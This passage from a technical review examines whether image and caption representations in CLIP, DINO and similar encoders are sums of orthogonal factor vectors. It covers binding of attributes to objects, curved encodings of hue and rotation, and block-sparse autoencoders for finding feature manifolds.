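The theorem also constrains only the part of the image vector that affects the outputs. The odds depend on the dot product of the image vector with the difference between two output vectors, so an interaction perpendicular to all such differences does not change the odds. In a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, these differences span at most 999 of the last hidden layer's 2,048 dimensions, and the theorem does not constrain the rest. It does not apply to earlier layers, such as those Aubry and Russell examined.

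The general version also allows partial additivity. If colour and viewpoint each interact with the kind of object but not with each other, their vectors add within each kind of object, but each kind needs its own set. Aubry and Russell fit cars and chairs separately, which suits this case.

None of this makes the factors orthogonal. If each part of a caption depends only on the corresponding part of the image, the colour part of the image vector is perpendicular to the object part of the caption vector, but the colour and object parts of the image vector can be at any angle to each other.

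### What recognition of new combinations requires

The second argument does yield right angles. Uselis and colleagues ask what a representation must look like if linear readouts trained on some combinations are to work on all of them. They set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of factor values, there is some region of the space that the readouts assign to that combination.
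- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted selection of combinations classify all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted selections give the same probabilities for every picture.

Transferability already implies divisibility. For k factors with two values each, the theorem covers two rules for which selections of combinations are permitted. The first rule permits any selection of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The second permits any selection made up of one combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single factor. With ten factors, there are 1,024 combinations, and a permitted selection has 513 under the first rule and 11 under the second. With two factors, both rules permit any three of the four combinations.

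The proof relies on a known result about gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. When gradient descent trains a linear readout with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and the classes are separable, the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin. If each class is taken to include all points between its members, that boundary crosses the shortest line between the two classes at its midpoint and at a right angle.

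The earlier toy network with the vectors (s, t, s × t) shows how an interaction can make a colour readout fail on an unseen combination. The red car is at (−1, −1, 1), the red chair at (−1, 1, −1), the blue car at (1, −1, −1) and the blue chair at (1, 1, 1). The sign of the first number always gives the correct colour, but gradient descent does not find this readout if the blue car is missing from training. The point between the two red pictures nearest to the blue chair is (−1, 0, 0), so the weights point from there to the blue chair, along (2, 1, 1). The boundary is where 2 × first + second + third = 1. For the blue car the left side is 0, so it is classified as red.

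Even when the factors add exactly, a readout can fail if they are not orthogonal. Suppose the red car is at (0, 0), the red chair at (2, 0), the blue car at (1, 1) and the blue chair at (3, 1). Changing either object from red to blue adds (1, 1), so the four points form a parallelogram, but not a rectangle. If the readout is trained without the blue car, the red picture nearest to the blue chair is the red chair, and the boundary runs where the two coordinates add up to 3. The blue car's coordinates add up to 2, so the readout again labels it red.

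### The proof for two factors

Each of the four possible training sets leaves out one picture. We scale each readout's score so that the training pictures closest to the boundary score +1 or −1.

In the training set without the blue car, the blue chair is the only blue picture, so it must lie on the edge of the margin, with a colour score of exactly +1. In each of the other three training sets, the only blue or only red picture must also lie on the edge, with a score of +1 if it is blue and −1 if it is red. Stability makes all four colour readouts identical, so both blue pictures score +1 and both red pictures score −1. By the same reasoning, the object readout gives +1 to both chairs and −1 to both cars.

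Now take the shortest line from the blue chair to the red pictures. Call its endpoint p and suppose that p lies a fraction λ of the way from the red chair to the red car. In the training set without the red car, the red chair is the only red picture. The shortest line from it to the blue pictures ends at a point q, a fraction γ of the way from the blue chair to the blue car. Both lines run along the colour weights and cross the same margin, so

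blue chair − p = q − red chair

The object score must change by the same amount on both sides. The blue chair scores 1 and p scores 1 − 2λ, a difference of 2λ. On the other side, q scores 1 − 2γ and the red chair scores 1, a difference of −2γ. Since the fractions λ and γ can't be negative, both must be zero, so p is the red chair.

Repainting the chair therefore moves its representation straight across the margin, along the colour weights. Repainting the car moves its representation by the same amount in the same direction, because the weights and margin are the same, so the factors add. Repainting leaves the object score unchanged, so the movement is perpendicular to the object weights, which point from car to chair. The representations of the four pictures therefore form a rectangle. Uselis and colleagues carry out the same steps for any number of two-valued factors.

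### The converse and the number of dimensions

Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that if two-valued factors add and are orthogonal, readouts trained in this way meet all three requirements. The vector from any red point to any blue point is then the colour step plus some combination of steps in the other factors. Those other steps are at right angles to the colour step, so by Pythagoras' theorem they can only make the vector longer. The shortest vector is therefore the colour step alone, which connects any two pictures that differ only in colour. One such pair in the training set is enough to put the boundary in the right place.

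This explains the figure of 2^(k−1) + 1. The combinations form 2^(k−1) pairs that differ only in colour, so any selection of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations must contain both members of at least one pair. The same is true for every other factor.

If the factors add but are not orthogonal, we can still compute the missing combinations from the factor vectors and fit readouts to the whole grid. Readouts fail on the slanted parallelogram only because gradient descent tends toward the largest margin on the training pictures. The need for orthogonality therefore comes from this way of training readouts, and other methods can work without it.

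Under a separate theorem, a representation needs at least k dimensions for linear readouts to identify k factors in every combination. Two dimensions are too few for three yes-or-no factors, for example, because the factors have eight combinations and three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions. The minimum number of dimensions doesn't depend on how many values each factor has, because each factor can have one coordinate, set to 1, 2, 3 and so on, and linear readouts can pick the nearest whole number. So a representation with 768 dimensions has room for up to 768 factors, and if it held that many orthogonal ones, the values of each would have to lie along a straight line.

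Trained vectors do not always reach this limit. Uselis and colleagues tested this by adjusting vectors and readouts without any pictures. Training with ordinary cross-entropy came closest to k dimensions. A variant that scores each value separately as present or absent typically needed about twice as many, and restricting the vectors to a sphere added roughly one dimension.

### How realistic are the assumptions?

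The theorem assumes a representation that already generalizes perfectly and derives a property it must have. It does not explain why training an image encoder would produce such a representation. In the proof, the encoder stays fixed and only the readouts change. In practice, developers train the encoder once, on a single collection of pictures. Uselis and colleagues list this among the limitations of their theory. The pretrained models they tested had projected scores of 0.4 to 0.6, so they do not have the exact structure.

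Stability is the most demanding requirement. Under the second rule, a permitted selection for ten factors has 11 combinations, and for each factor one of the two values appears in only one of them. A readout trained on only one blue picture must give the same probabilities as a readout trained on a different one. An ordinary classifier is unlikely to do this. The other rule requires more than half of all combinations, far more than web captions contain.

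Exact equality of probabilities also depends on how the scores are scaled. If gradient descent runs indefinitely on separable classes, the weights keep growing and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. Any two readouts that classify every picture correctly would then give nearly the same probabilities, whether or not the factors add. The proof avoids this by comparing the scaled readouts. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealization and leave approximate versions to future work, so the theorem gives no estimate of how much interaction a slightly unstable model could contain.

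The restriction to two values per factor is easier to relax. A grid with many values is additive if every smaller grid with two values of each factor is additive, so the conclusion extends to the full grid if the requirements hold for every such smaller grid, with readouts trained on only those values. The proof does not cover a readout that chooses among ten colours at once.

Uselis and colleagues have another result for factors with many values that does not depend on the training method. Suppose the readout for "red" gives one fixed score to every red picture and another to every other picture, and all the other readouts behave the same way. Then replacing each representation with the sum of its factor vectors leaves every score unchanged, so any interaction between factors has no effect on the scores. This pattern of scores requires many more dimensions, at least 1 + k(n − 1) for k factors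 with n values each. It is also unrealistic for factors with a natural order, since a readout for "large" will usually give a higher score to a medium object than to a tiny one.

Linear readouts are a reasonable assumption for CLIP and for the final layer of most classifiers. If the readout is nonlinear, Uselis and colleagues treat all of its layers except the last as part of the encoder. The theorem then applies to the input of that last layer, and earlier representations need not be additive.

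### What happens during training

Neither argument covers how a network changes during training. Trager and colleagues studied this in 2024 with a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use. It received two tokens, the units of a transformer's input, and was trained to predict a third. Each token was a number from 1 to 10. The researchers chose the probabilities of the combinations and measured the interaction between the two inputs as training progressed.

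In one version, the two input tokens were independent given the third, so the theorem predicted additive vectors. The vectors were already roughly additive before training and remained so. In another version, the researchers shuffled the list of input pairs, so that the independent factors no longer corresponded to individual tokens. The vectors were not additive in these factors at first but became so with training. In the last version, the probabilities had no such independent factors, and training removed the network's initial rough additivity.

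The additivity present before training comes from the architecture. Each token enters the network as a separate vector, and even random weights preserve some of that separation, as they did for shared words in the untrained text encoder.

The experiment supports the first argument, since training moved the vectors towards a sum when the factors were independent and away from a sum when they were not. But the test was small, and the researchers used artificial data with the independence built in. The factors may not be independent in the captions and photographs that CLIP learns from.

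Most scene factors probably resemble the shuffled version. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and treats each one as a token. The colours of an object on the left and an object on the right affect different patches, so even an untrained network may keep them partly separate. A change of lighting or viewpoint affects nearly every patch, in ways that depend on the shapes in the scene. Any additivity for lighting and viewpoint would therefore have to come mainly from training.

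## Does the sum hold when a scene contains several objects?

Most of the tests so far used pictures of a single object. With two objects, a sum of attributes runs into a new difficulty. Suppose a picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, and each attribute contributes its own vector:

z = m + u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere)

If an image's vector is the sum of one vector per attribute, a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere gets the same vector as a picture of a blue cube and a red sphere. Both sums have the same four terms (red, blue, cube and sphere), so no readout of that vector can recover which object is red.

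Binding means representing which attributes belong to the same object. It is a form of interaction, because "red" has to contribute something different when the cube is red than when the sphere is. An exact sum of attributes can't capture this, so a network that binds must have a residual, meaning a part of its representation that the sum leaves out.

Giving each attribute a separate vector for each position solves only part of the problem. If "red on the left" and "red on the right" have different vectors, the two pictures no longer get the same sum. But a linear readout still can't recover the cube's colour when the cube can be on either side. The cube is red if red and the cube are both on the left or both on the right, and no weighted sum of "red is on the left" and "the cube is on the left" gives the right answer in all four cases.

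### Binding in pictures and in captions

At first, CLIP seems to add up attributes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, had it choose between the correct caption for a picture of two objects and a caption with the attributes swapped. CLIP was right 56 per cent of the time on CLEVR, which has rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders, and 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, on PUG:SPARE, which has realistic renderings of coloured animals.

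They then trained a linear readout for each kind of object to name its colour, out of eight, from the image vector alone. The readouts were right 96 per cent of the time on CLEVR and 95 per cent on PUG:SPARE. Readouts trained on caption vectors made almost no mistakes. For comparison, they also trained encoders to register which attributes were present without assigning them to objects. Readouts on the image vectors from these encoders were right only 66 per cent of the time.

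So CLIP's image and caption vectors both contain the binding, but in different directions. Multiplying every caption vector by a single learned matrix, without changing either encoder, raised accuracy at choosing between captions from 50 to 94 per cent on PUG:SPARE.

### Scenes into objects, objects into attributes

If image vectors contain binding, they can't be exact sums of attributes. They might still be sums of objects. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, tested a sum with two levels. With all vectors measured from the overall mean, it reads

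z ≈ u(red cube) + u(blue sphere)

u(red cube) ≈ u(red) + u(cube)

The first level allows binding because "red cube" has its own vector, but the second level, if it were exact, would rule binding out.

They estimated both kinds of vector by averaging. The object vector for "red cube" is the average representation of all scenes that contain a red cube, whatever the other object is. The attribute vector for "red" is the average over all scenes that contain anything red. In a variant, they averaged separately for each position, such as first or second in a caption.

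PUG:SPARE has 96 combinations of colour and animal and 7,392 scenes, which is the number of ordered pairs of objects that share neither colour nor animal. The table gives R² for these scenes, first without and then with position in the model.

| Image encoder | Scenes from objects | Objects from attributes | Scenes from attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.35 / 0.83 | 0.30 / 0.71 |
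| Untrained | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.25 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.34 |

These scores are computed on the whole representation without whitening, so they are not comparable with the scores of 0.4 to 0.6 for single objects. The untrained encoder gets more than half of CLIP's score for scenes from objects, probably because the two animals occupy different patches.

Position matters much more for attributes than for objects. Much of an attribute's contribution probably depends on which side it is on and cancels out in an average over both sides. The R² of 0.71 therefore comes from a sum that treats "red on the left" and "red on the right" as different attributes.

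The fit is closer for captions at both levels. Objects explain 90 to 92 per cent of the variance among CLIP's caption vectors, and attributes explain 83 to 84 per cent.

### Which part carries the binding

Attributes explain most of the variance that objects explain, so Uselis and colleagues tested whether the object level adds much. They subtracted the attribute vectors of both objects from each image vector and trained new linear readouts on the remainder, then repeated the test subtracting the object vectors instead. A scene counted as correct only if the readout scored everything present above everything absent. As a control, they subtracted the vectors of randomly chosen other attributes or objects.

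| Subtracted from CLIP's image vectors | Attributes recognised | Objects recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Attribute vectors | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Object vectors | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Wrong attribute vectors | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Wrong object vectors | 0.86 | 0.92 |

After the subtraction, a linear readout can still recognise a red cube, even though none can recognise red. A linear readout for "red" can work only if scenes with something red differ on average from scenes without, and the subtraction removes nearly all of that difference. It leaves what distinguishes a red cube from other red things and other cubes. The colours could still be worked out from the recognised objects, but that takes a further, nonlinear step.

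Here too, a sum can have a high R² and still lose the information one needs. Suppose a network represents each object by three numbers, (10s, 10t, s × t), where s is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and t is 1 for a cube and −1 for a sphere. The network then adds up the numbers of all objects in the scene. A sum of attributes reproduces 99.5 per cent of the variance. But a red cube with a blue sphere gives (0, 0, 2), and a blue cube with a red sphere gives (0, 0, −2). These scenes differ only in the third number, so all the information about which object is red is in the remaining 0.5 per cent.

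The removal test locates the binding, but it does not show that training produced it. Even in the untrained image encoder, subtracting the attribute vectors cut attribute recognition from 0.76 to 0.06, while object recognition fell only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.66.

### Replacing one object

If a scene's vector is the sum of its objects' vectors, we can edit the scene by swapping one object vector for another. For example, to turn a red cube green, we compute z − u(red cube) + u(green cube). Uselis and colleagues made such edits and looked for the real scene whose vector was closest to the result. For CLIP on CLEVR, this was the intended scene almost every time. Object vectors taken from pictures of a single object worked nearly as well, at 97 per cent, so a cube contributes much the same vector alone as it does with other objects. DINOv2 did less well on PUG:SPARE, where the closest scene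 was the right one 48 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent when the additive model included position.

These figures apply only to scenes whose two objects have nothing in common. When the objects shared a colour or a shape, CLIP's success rate on CLEVR dropped to 38 per cent with vectors averaged over scenes, and to 8 per cent with vectors from single-object pictures. A larger CLIP model reached only 10 per cent with the averaged vectors. About two in five possible pairs of CLEVR objects share a colour or a shape, because the dataset has only eight colours and three shapes.

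Uselis and colleagues suggest that the contributions of similar objects overlap. For example, "red" might be represented about equally strongly whether a scene contains one red object or two. Subtracting the red cube's vector would then also remove the redness that should remain for the red sphere. Weaker edits, which subtract and add only part of each object vector, often worked better in such scenes, which is consistent with this explanation.

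### More objects and less tidy pictures

For CLEVR scenes with three objects, the object-level sum explains 72 per cent of the variance and the attribute-level sum explains 67 per cent. The reconstructed vector is closest to the right scene 76 per cent of the time, or 65 per cent when objects partly hide one another.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from rendered scenes and template captions, because Uselis and colleagues know of no real photographs of several objects that cover every combination of attributes. As a partial substitute, they used an image generator to make 625 pictures of pairs of household objects with printed patterns, such as a striped mug next to a floral vase. The sum of two object vectors identified the right picture 54 per cent of the time, against 0.16 per cent by chance. The sum therefore holds under some variation in size, shape and colour, but generated product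 photographs on a plain background are still very different from real photographs of a street or a kitchen.

In crowded scenes, a single vector loses much of the binding, the information about which features belong to the same object. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) used pictures that each contained 18 objects drawn from 64 combinations of colour and shape. They measured how much DINOv2's summary vector reduces uncertainty about which of the 64 combinations are present. Linear readouts removed 14 per cent of that uncertainty, almost entirely by identifying which colours and shapes occurred at all. They recovered less than 1 per cent of the information about how those colours and shapes were paired.

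Readouts that multiply pairs of numbers from the summary vector removed 45 per cent of the uncertainty, and deep networks removed 49 per cent. If the summary vector were a sum of 64 clearly distinct object vectors, linear readouts would have done far better. Either the object-level sum does not hold for this many objects, or the object vectors are too similar to be told apart. The vectors for individual patches, which the network computes before the summary vector, kept 92 per cent of the information. Each patch vector mainly describes its own part of the picture, so the objects do not have to share a single vector.

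### Why familiar objects do not predict new ones

An object vector that differs from the sum of its attributes could still follow a rule. If so, the vector for a blue sphere should be predictable from other blue things and other spheres. Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict CLIP's vector for a two-object scene from a list of both objects' attributes. They tested the networks on scenes containing only objects absent from the networks' training data, and evaluated the predictions using readouts trained on real CLIP vectors.

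The predicted vectors almost always had the right attributes but rarely the right objects. The best of many settings got the objects right for only 17 per cent of scenes with CLIP's image vectors, 10 per cent with DINOv2's and 21 per cent with CLIP's caption vectors. Two other prediction methods, both based on decision trees, did no better.

Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP combines attributes into objects differently for each combination, almost as if it had memorised each object. They think this probably explains why CLIP fails to match pictures with their captions. If the image and text encoders followed the same simple rule, their outputs would match even for objects that neither was trained on, but separate solutions for every object don't guarantee this.

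However, the small networks had few examples from which to learn a rule, because CLEVR has only 24 combinations of colour and shape and PUG:SPARE has 96 of colour and animal. Their failure shows that any rule in CLIP is hard to learn from so few examples, but not that there is no rule.

### Multiplying attributes

Uselis and colleagues trained transformer encoders from scratch to test whether encoders of this kind can learn a general rule. One encoded scenes of up to two objects, and the other encoded descriptions of single attributes or objects, with a training objective similar to CLIP's. The scenes were lists of symbols instead of pictures, so the researchers could control exactly which objects the model had seen. The test scenes contained only objects absent from training.

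The models learned to recognise attributes early, but learned to recognise objects only after they had seen a large enough share of the possible combinations. They needed about half when there were 400 possible objects, and about 30 per cent when there were 2,500 or more. In the largest experiment, which had 125,000 possible objects, accuracy on new objects rose from below chance to nearly perfect when the share increased from 30 to 40 per cent. Small neural networks could also predict these models' vectors for new objects, but not CLIP's.

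A sum of attributes did not describe the successful models, but adding products did. In its simplest form, the formula for the red cube and blue sphere is

z = u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere) + v(red) ∘ v(cube) + v(blue) ∘ v(sphere)

where ∘ means to multiply two vectors number by number. To see why this helps, let each v be a single number, 1 for red and for cube and −1 for blue and for sphere. The products for a red cube and a blue sphere add up to 1 + 1 = 2, and those for a blue cube and a red sphere to −1 − 1 = −2. The rule also extends to new objects, because the vector for a green cube requires only the vectors for "green" and "cube". Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 vectors v, where a separate vector for each object would take 100.

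An alternative formula, which multiplies the attributes of both objects together, fitted even better, especially with many possible objects. The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the product would be the same for both pairings if "red" always had the same v. The formula avoids this by giving each attribute a different v for the first and the second object. Its better fit also means that scenes in these models are not quite sums of objects, since the product combines both objects in a single term.

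Across about 500 models with different settings, the models that recognised new objects well were also the ones the product formula described well. This is a correlation, but the same result appeared in models trained on noisy pictures of coloured squares with coloured borders, even when the squares overlapped. In CLIP and DINOv2, the product formula recovered the attributes but almost none of the objects.

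### Does the geometry forbid binding?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Is CLIP ideal?* that no amount of training could solve the problem. They claim to prove that no system that compares pictures and captions by angle, as CLIP does, can represent both a scene's content and its binding.

The proof begins with a picture of a cube and a sphere, whose vector should be close to the vectors for "cube" and "sphere" and far from those for all other objects. Kang and colleagues therefore look for the z that maximises

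z · cube + z · sphere − (sum of z · w over all other objects w)

If the vectors for all objects cancel out, as random directions roughly do, the best z points along cube + sphere. Next, a picture of a red cube should stay close to pictures of other cubes but lean towards the word "red", so they write its vector as

red cube = (1 − δ) cube + p × red

with δ small. Adding the corresponding vector for a blue sphere gives a total that does not depend on which object is red.

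The first step of this argument agrees with the measurements, since scenes in CLIP are roughly sums of objects, but the second does not. Kang and colleagues allow for an extra term in the vector of the red cube but treat it as random noise, and they show in simulations that the two scenes still get nearly the same vector. In CLIP, the extra term depends on the combination of attributes, and a readout can use it even though it is small. Nearly equal vectors also meet their own condition for binding, which only requires the two vectors to differ.

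They also conclude that no new projection of CLIP's vectors could help. This is hard to reconcile with the learned matrix that raised accuracy on PUG:SPARE to 94 per cent, because no matrix could have separated the two scenes if they had the same vector.

*The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* (Lo, 2026) disputes the first step. A picture matches the objects it contains as long as they score higher against its vector than all absent objects do. Many vectors meet this condition besides the one that maximises the total score. Lo proves that object vectors can be placed in N dimensions so that every scene of up to N/2 objects has a range of suitable directions. Each scene is then assigned its own direction from that range, which its picture and caption share. Their dot product is 1, and every other caption scores lower with that picture, including the one with the attributes swapped.

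This construction is a look-up table, and Lo's list of conditions omits some of those set by Kang and colleagues, such as the requirement that pictures of the same object stay close together. The construction therefore refutes the claim that binding and object recognition are incompatible, but not every claim in the earlier paper.

Products of attributes are a more practical solution. If the vectors v consist of random signs, swapping two attributes in the correct caption lowers its score by about 2/k in a scene with k objects, so the difference shrinks as the number of objects grows but does not vanish. However, products alone would make "a cube" unrelated to "a red cube", which is a good reason for the formulas above to keep the sum of attributes too.

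Lo argues that the main obstacle today is that training hardly rewards binding. CLIP learns to pick out an image's caption from the captions of other images, which rarely contain the same words in a different arrangement. If one wrong caption in a thousand is a swapped version of the right one, perfect binding lowers the training loss by at most about 0.0007 in Lo's simplified setting, where guessing gives a loss of 0.69. When Uselis and colleagues trained models from scratch, they deliberately included objects with swapped attributes as wrong answers. The success of those models therefore shows what this type of encoder can learn from suitable data, but is weak evidence of what it would learn from web captions.

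In Lo's analysis, one limit remains for descriptions with parts inside parts. If a code combines two items at each level, the difference between a correct and a swapped description halves with every further level. In Lo's simulations with 512 dimensions, the difference was still detectable at two levels of nesting. The result applies to codes built by repeated multiplication and addition, and other encoders might not have this limit.

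### How current models do

Encoders in use today bind poorly. In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) took 80 natural-looking generated scenes and changed one detail at a time, such as the colour of a tin, to make 1,776 pairs of nearly identical pictures. A model has to match both pictures in a pair to their captions, which random scores would achieve one time in six. None of the 22 encoders they tested did better than that. Only about a fifth of the edits swap something between two objects, so the benchmark tests much more than binding.

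*Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) shows that scores of this kind also depend on how the vectors are compared. The vectors of two captions with the same words share a large part, as they would if each were a sum of attributes, and differ by a small part that contains the binding. When the task is to choose between the two captions for a given picture, the shared part adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice. When the task is to choose between two pictures for a given caption, the shared part favours whichever picture is closer to it, and this can outweigh the binding.

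Anudeep and Poddar removed the common part from the picture vectors and changed nothing else. On ColorSwap, a benchmark of captions with swapped colours, the share of fully correct matches rose from 12 to 36 per cent for a small CLIP model and from 37 to 67 per cent for a large SigLIP model. The correction requires both captions in advance, so it is of little use for searching a large collection. In every pair that still failed, at least one picture was closer to the wrong caption.

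## Do hue, orientation and lighting each follow a straight line?

Binding is a problem for additivity, because the contribution of "red" depends on which object is red. Whether a factor follows a straight line is a separate question, and a representation can pass either test while failing the other. Let h be an object's hue, as an angle on the colour wheel between 0 degrees (red) and 120 degrees (green), and let s be a number for its shape. Four simple codes cover all the possibilities:

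| Code | Do hue and shape add? | Does hue follow a straight line? |
|---|---|---|
| (h, s) | Yes | Yes |
| (cos h, sin h, s) | Yes | No |
| (s × h, s) | No | Yes |
| (s cos h, s sin h, s) | No | No |

The second code is an exact sum of (cos h, sin h, 0) and (0, 0, s), so repainting a red object yellow moves the representation by the same vector whatever the object's shape. But no single direction corresponds to a change in hue. The step from red to yellow (60 degrees) is (−0.5, 0.87, 0), while the equally large step from yellow to green is (−1, 0, 0). If the code continues around the wheel, the step from cyan to blue is the exact reverse of the step from red to yellow.

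Principal component analysis can show whether a factor follows a straight line. For hues spaced evenly around the whole wheel, the best single direction accounts for only half of the variance that hue causes. R² cannot reveal this curvature, because a curved factor leaves no residual as long as its curve is the same for every value of the other factors.

### Why a full turn does not fit on a line

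Suppose a network represents each hue by a single number f(h), and that a slight change of hue changes the number only slightly. Compare each hue with its opposite on the wheel:

d(h) = f(h) − f(h + 180°)

Half a turn later the two hues have swapped places, so d(h + 180°) = −d(h). If d changes continuously, it must pass through zero somewhere in that half turn, and there two opposite hues get the same number. Only a sudden jump somewhere on the wheel could avoid this. The usual networks compute continuous functions of the pixels, so their output can change steeply but cannot jump. The same argument applies to a chair that turns all the way round.

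Two numbers are enough, since they can describe a circle. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) give the general rule in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. If the values of a feature correspond one to one and continuously with the vectors that represent them, the vectors form a shape with the same topology as the values. A range with two ends becomes a curve with two ends, and a circle becomes a closed loop, which may be stretched or bent.

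The one-to-one condition can fail. In Aubry and Russell's plots, mirror-image views of a car nearly coincide, so the path folds back on itself. If they coincided exactly, the path could be straight, but the representation would not distinguish left from right.

A factor also has to vary through a full cycle to form a loop. Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that ordered factors need few dimensions, but they limited the orientation of the dSprites shapes to less than a quarter turn, so they did not test full rotations. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives an example from MolmoBot, a model that controls a robot arm. As the robot's wrist rotates, the model's internal vector traces an open arc, because the joints cannot make a full turn.

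### Reading a value and changing it

Linear readouts work well on curves, so we can learn little about a factor's shape from them. On the circle (cos h, sin h), a readout for a particular hue c can use the weights (cos c, sin c). Its score, cos(h − c), is highest when h equals c, so a set of such readouts can identify any number of hues.

Changing a value is harder. Suppose the representation follows a helix as a factor's value t increases:

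(t, cos t, sin t)

The first number is t itself, so a linear readout with the weights (1, 0, 0) is exact. But steering with these weights, which means adding a multiple of them to the vector to change what the model does, can move the vector off the helix. Adding π times the weights to the vector at t = 0 gives (3.14, 1, 0). The readout is then 3.14, as intended, but the helix passes through (3.14, −1, 0) at that value, and no point on it is closer than two units to the steered vector. Later layers would receive a vector that no picture produces, and this would not be detectable from the readout.

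Using the difference between two real points does not help much. The step from t = 0 to t = π is (3.14, −2, 0). Adding the same step again at t = π gives (6.28, −3, 0), which is four units from the correct point, (6.28, 1, 0).

If the factors add, swapping factor vectors still works, because z − u(t₁) + u(t₂) is exactly the right point on the helix for any object. But the swap requires knowing the current value t₁ and having a separate vector for every value.

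A helix is a strange way to store a number that would fit on a line, but Modell and colleagues suggest why a network might bend a factor. Along a straight line, every weighted sum rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant. No weighted sum can therefore be highest for objects of medium size. If the representation also contains the square of the size, one can:

−(t − ½)² = −t² + t − ¼

Their construction needs a path through p + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial up to degree p available in this way. They call it a sensible working hypothesis that networks arrange their representations for such computations, but they do not show that training produces this arrangement.

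MolmoBot represents the distance between the robot's gripper and its target along two nearly perpendicular directions, even though distance is a single number that doesn't loop back on itself as hue does. The representation changes mostly along one direction at distances above about 15 centimetres and mostly along the other at shorter distances, so it traces an L as the gripper approaches the target. By contrast, when the gripper's position follows a straight path through the room, its representation stays nearly straight within the three dimensions that a linear readout uses. The path may still bend in other directions, which the readout ignores.

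### Disentanglement as symmetry

Researchers who try to learn disentangled representations, with separate parts for separate factors, faced the same difficulty. If each factor must have a single coordinate, a full rotation can never qualify. Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, therefore started from transformations, such as moving an object, rotating it or shifting its hue. These transformations form a group, which means that one can combine any two of them and undo each one. When the group splits into subgroups, such as one for position and one for size, a representation is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each responding to only one subgroup. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) points out that these subspaces can have any number of dimensions, so a circle is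 acceptable.

A stricter version, which *Quantifying and Learning Linear Symmetry-Based Disentanglement* (2020) sets out formally, requires each transformation to act on its subspace as a matrix. On the hue circle, a shift by an angle a does so:

cos(h + a) = cos a × cos h − sin a × sin h

sin(h + a) = sin a × cos h + cos a × sin h

The matrix is the same for every starting hue, so one can steer around a circle by applying a fixed rotation but not by adding a fixed vector.

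The definition does not guarantee a sum if some factor lies outside the group. Hue shifts form a group, but a list of object shapes does not. In the code (s cos h, s sin h, s), where h is the hue and s is a number for the shape, the same rotation shifts the hue correctly for every shape. But the radius of the hue circle depends on the shape, so the code cannot be written as a hue term plus a shape term.

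Bouchacourt and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *Addressing the Topological Defects of Disentanglement via Distributed Operators*, which is that an exact encoder of rotation would have to be discontinuous around every symmetric picture. For example, an equilateral triangle looks the same after a turn of 120 degrees. If one corner sticks out very slightly, the turned picture differs very slightly from the original. But a code that represents rotation must still place the two pictures a third of the way round the circle from each other, which is 1.73 units apart on a circle of radius 1, however small the bump on the corner is.

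A continuous network can shrink the circle as a shape becomes more symmetric, but then the effect of a rotation depends on the shape, so the two factors interact. Exact additivity was already impossible for full rotations in dSprites because of the square, and the problem also arises for shapes that are only nearly symmetric.

### Sums of curves and surfaces

If factors follow curves, a method that looks for single directions will miss part of the structure. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, assume instead that representations are an additive mixture of manifolds. A manifold here is a curve, a surface or something similar in more dimensions, and the representation x is a sum

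x = m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k

in which each term is a point on the manifold of one feature. The vector u(red) for the red chair would be one point on the manifold for colour. The ordinary linear representation hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight line, and here too the sum includes only the few features that are present.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a long list of directions and approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Fel and colleagues group the directions into blocks. For each input, their block-sparse method computes a set of coordinates for every block, keeps the blocks whose sets have the greatest length and sets the rest to zero. It then adds up the directions in the remaining blocks, weighted by their coordinates. Training adjusts the directions so that these sums closely match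 the network's vectors. The length of a block's coordinates indicates how strongly a feature is present, and the coordinates themselves indicate where on the feature's manifold the input lies. With one direction per block, the method reduces to a sparse autoencoder.

A single block of two directions can represent a circle, but an autoencoder that can use only a few directions at a time tends to cover it with many directions, each representing a short arc.

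Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with 128 known features. Half were straight segments, and the others were circles, discs, spheres, helices and other curved shapes. Each of the 300,000 training vectors was the exact sum of four features. For each feature, they picked the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the variance in the feature's contribution that block reproduced. Three variants of the method averaged between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best achievable score of 0.99. The sparse autoencoder averaged 0.53, even though they let it use as many directions as each feature needed.

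The artificial data match the method's assumptions exactly, with no noise or interactions. The scores are good evidence that the method finds sums of curves where they exist, but not that vision networks contain such sums.

Fel and colleagues studied a real network, DINOv3, a recent member of the DINO family. They counted the bits needed to record an image patch's vector to a given accuracy, including the bits for listing the active features. Blocks needed fewer bits than single directions. In the main variant, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, though nearby block sizes gave similar results.

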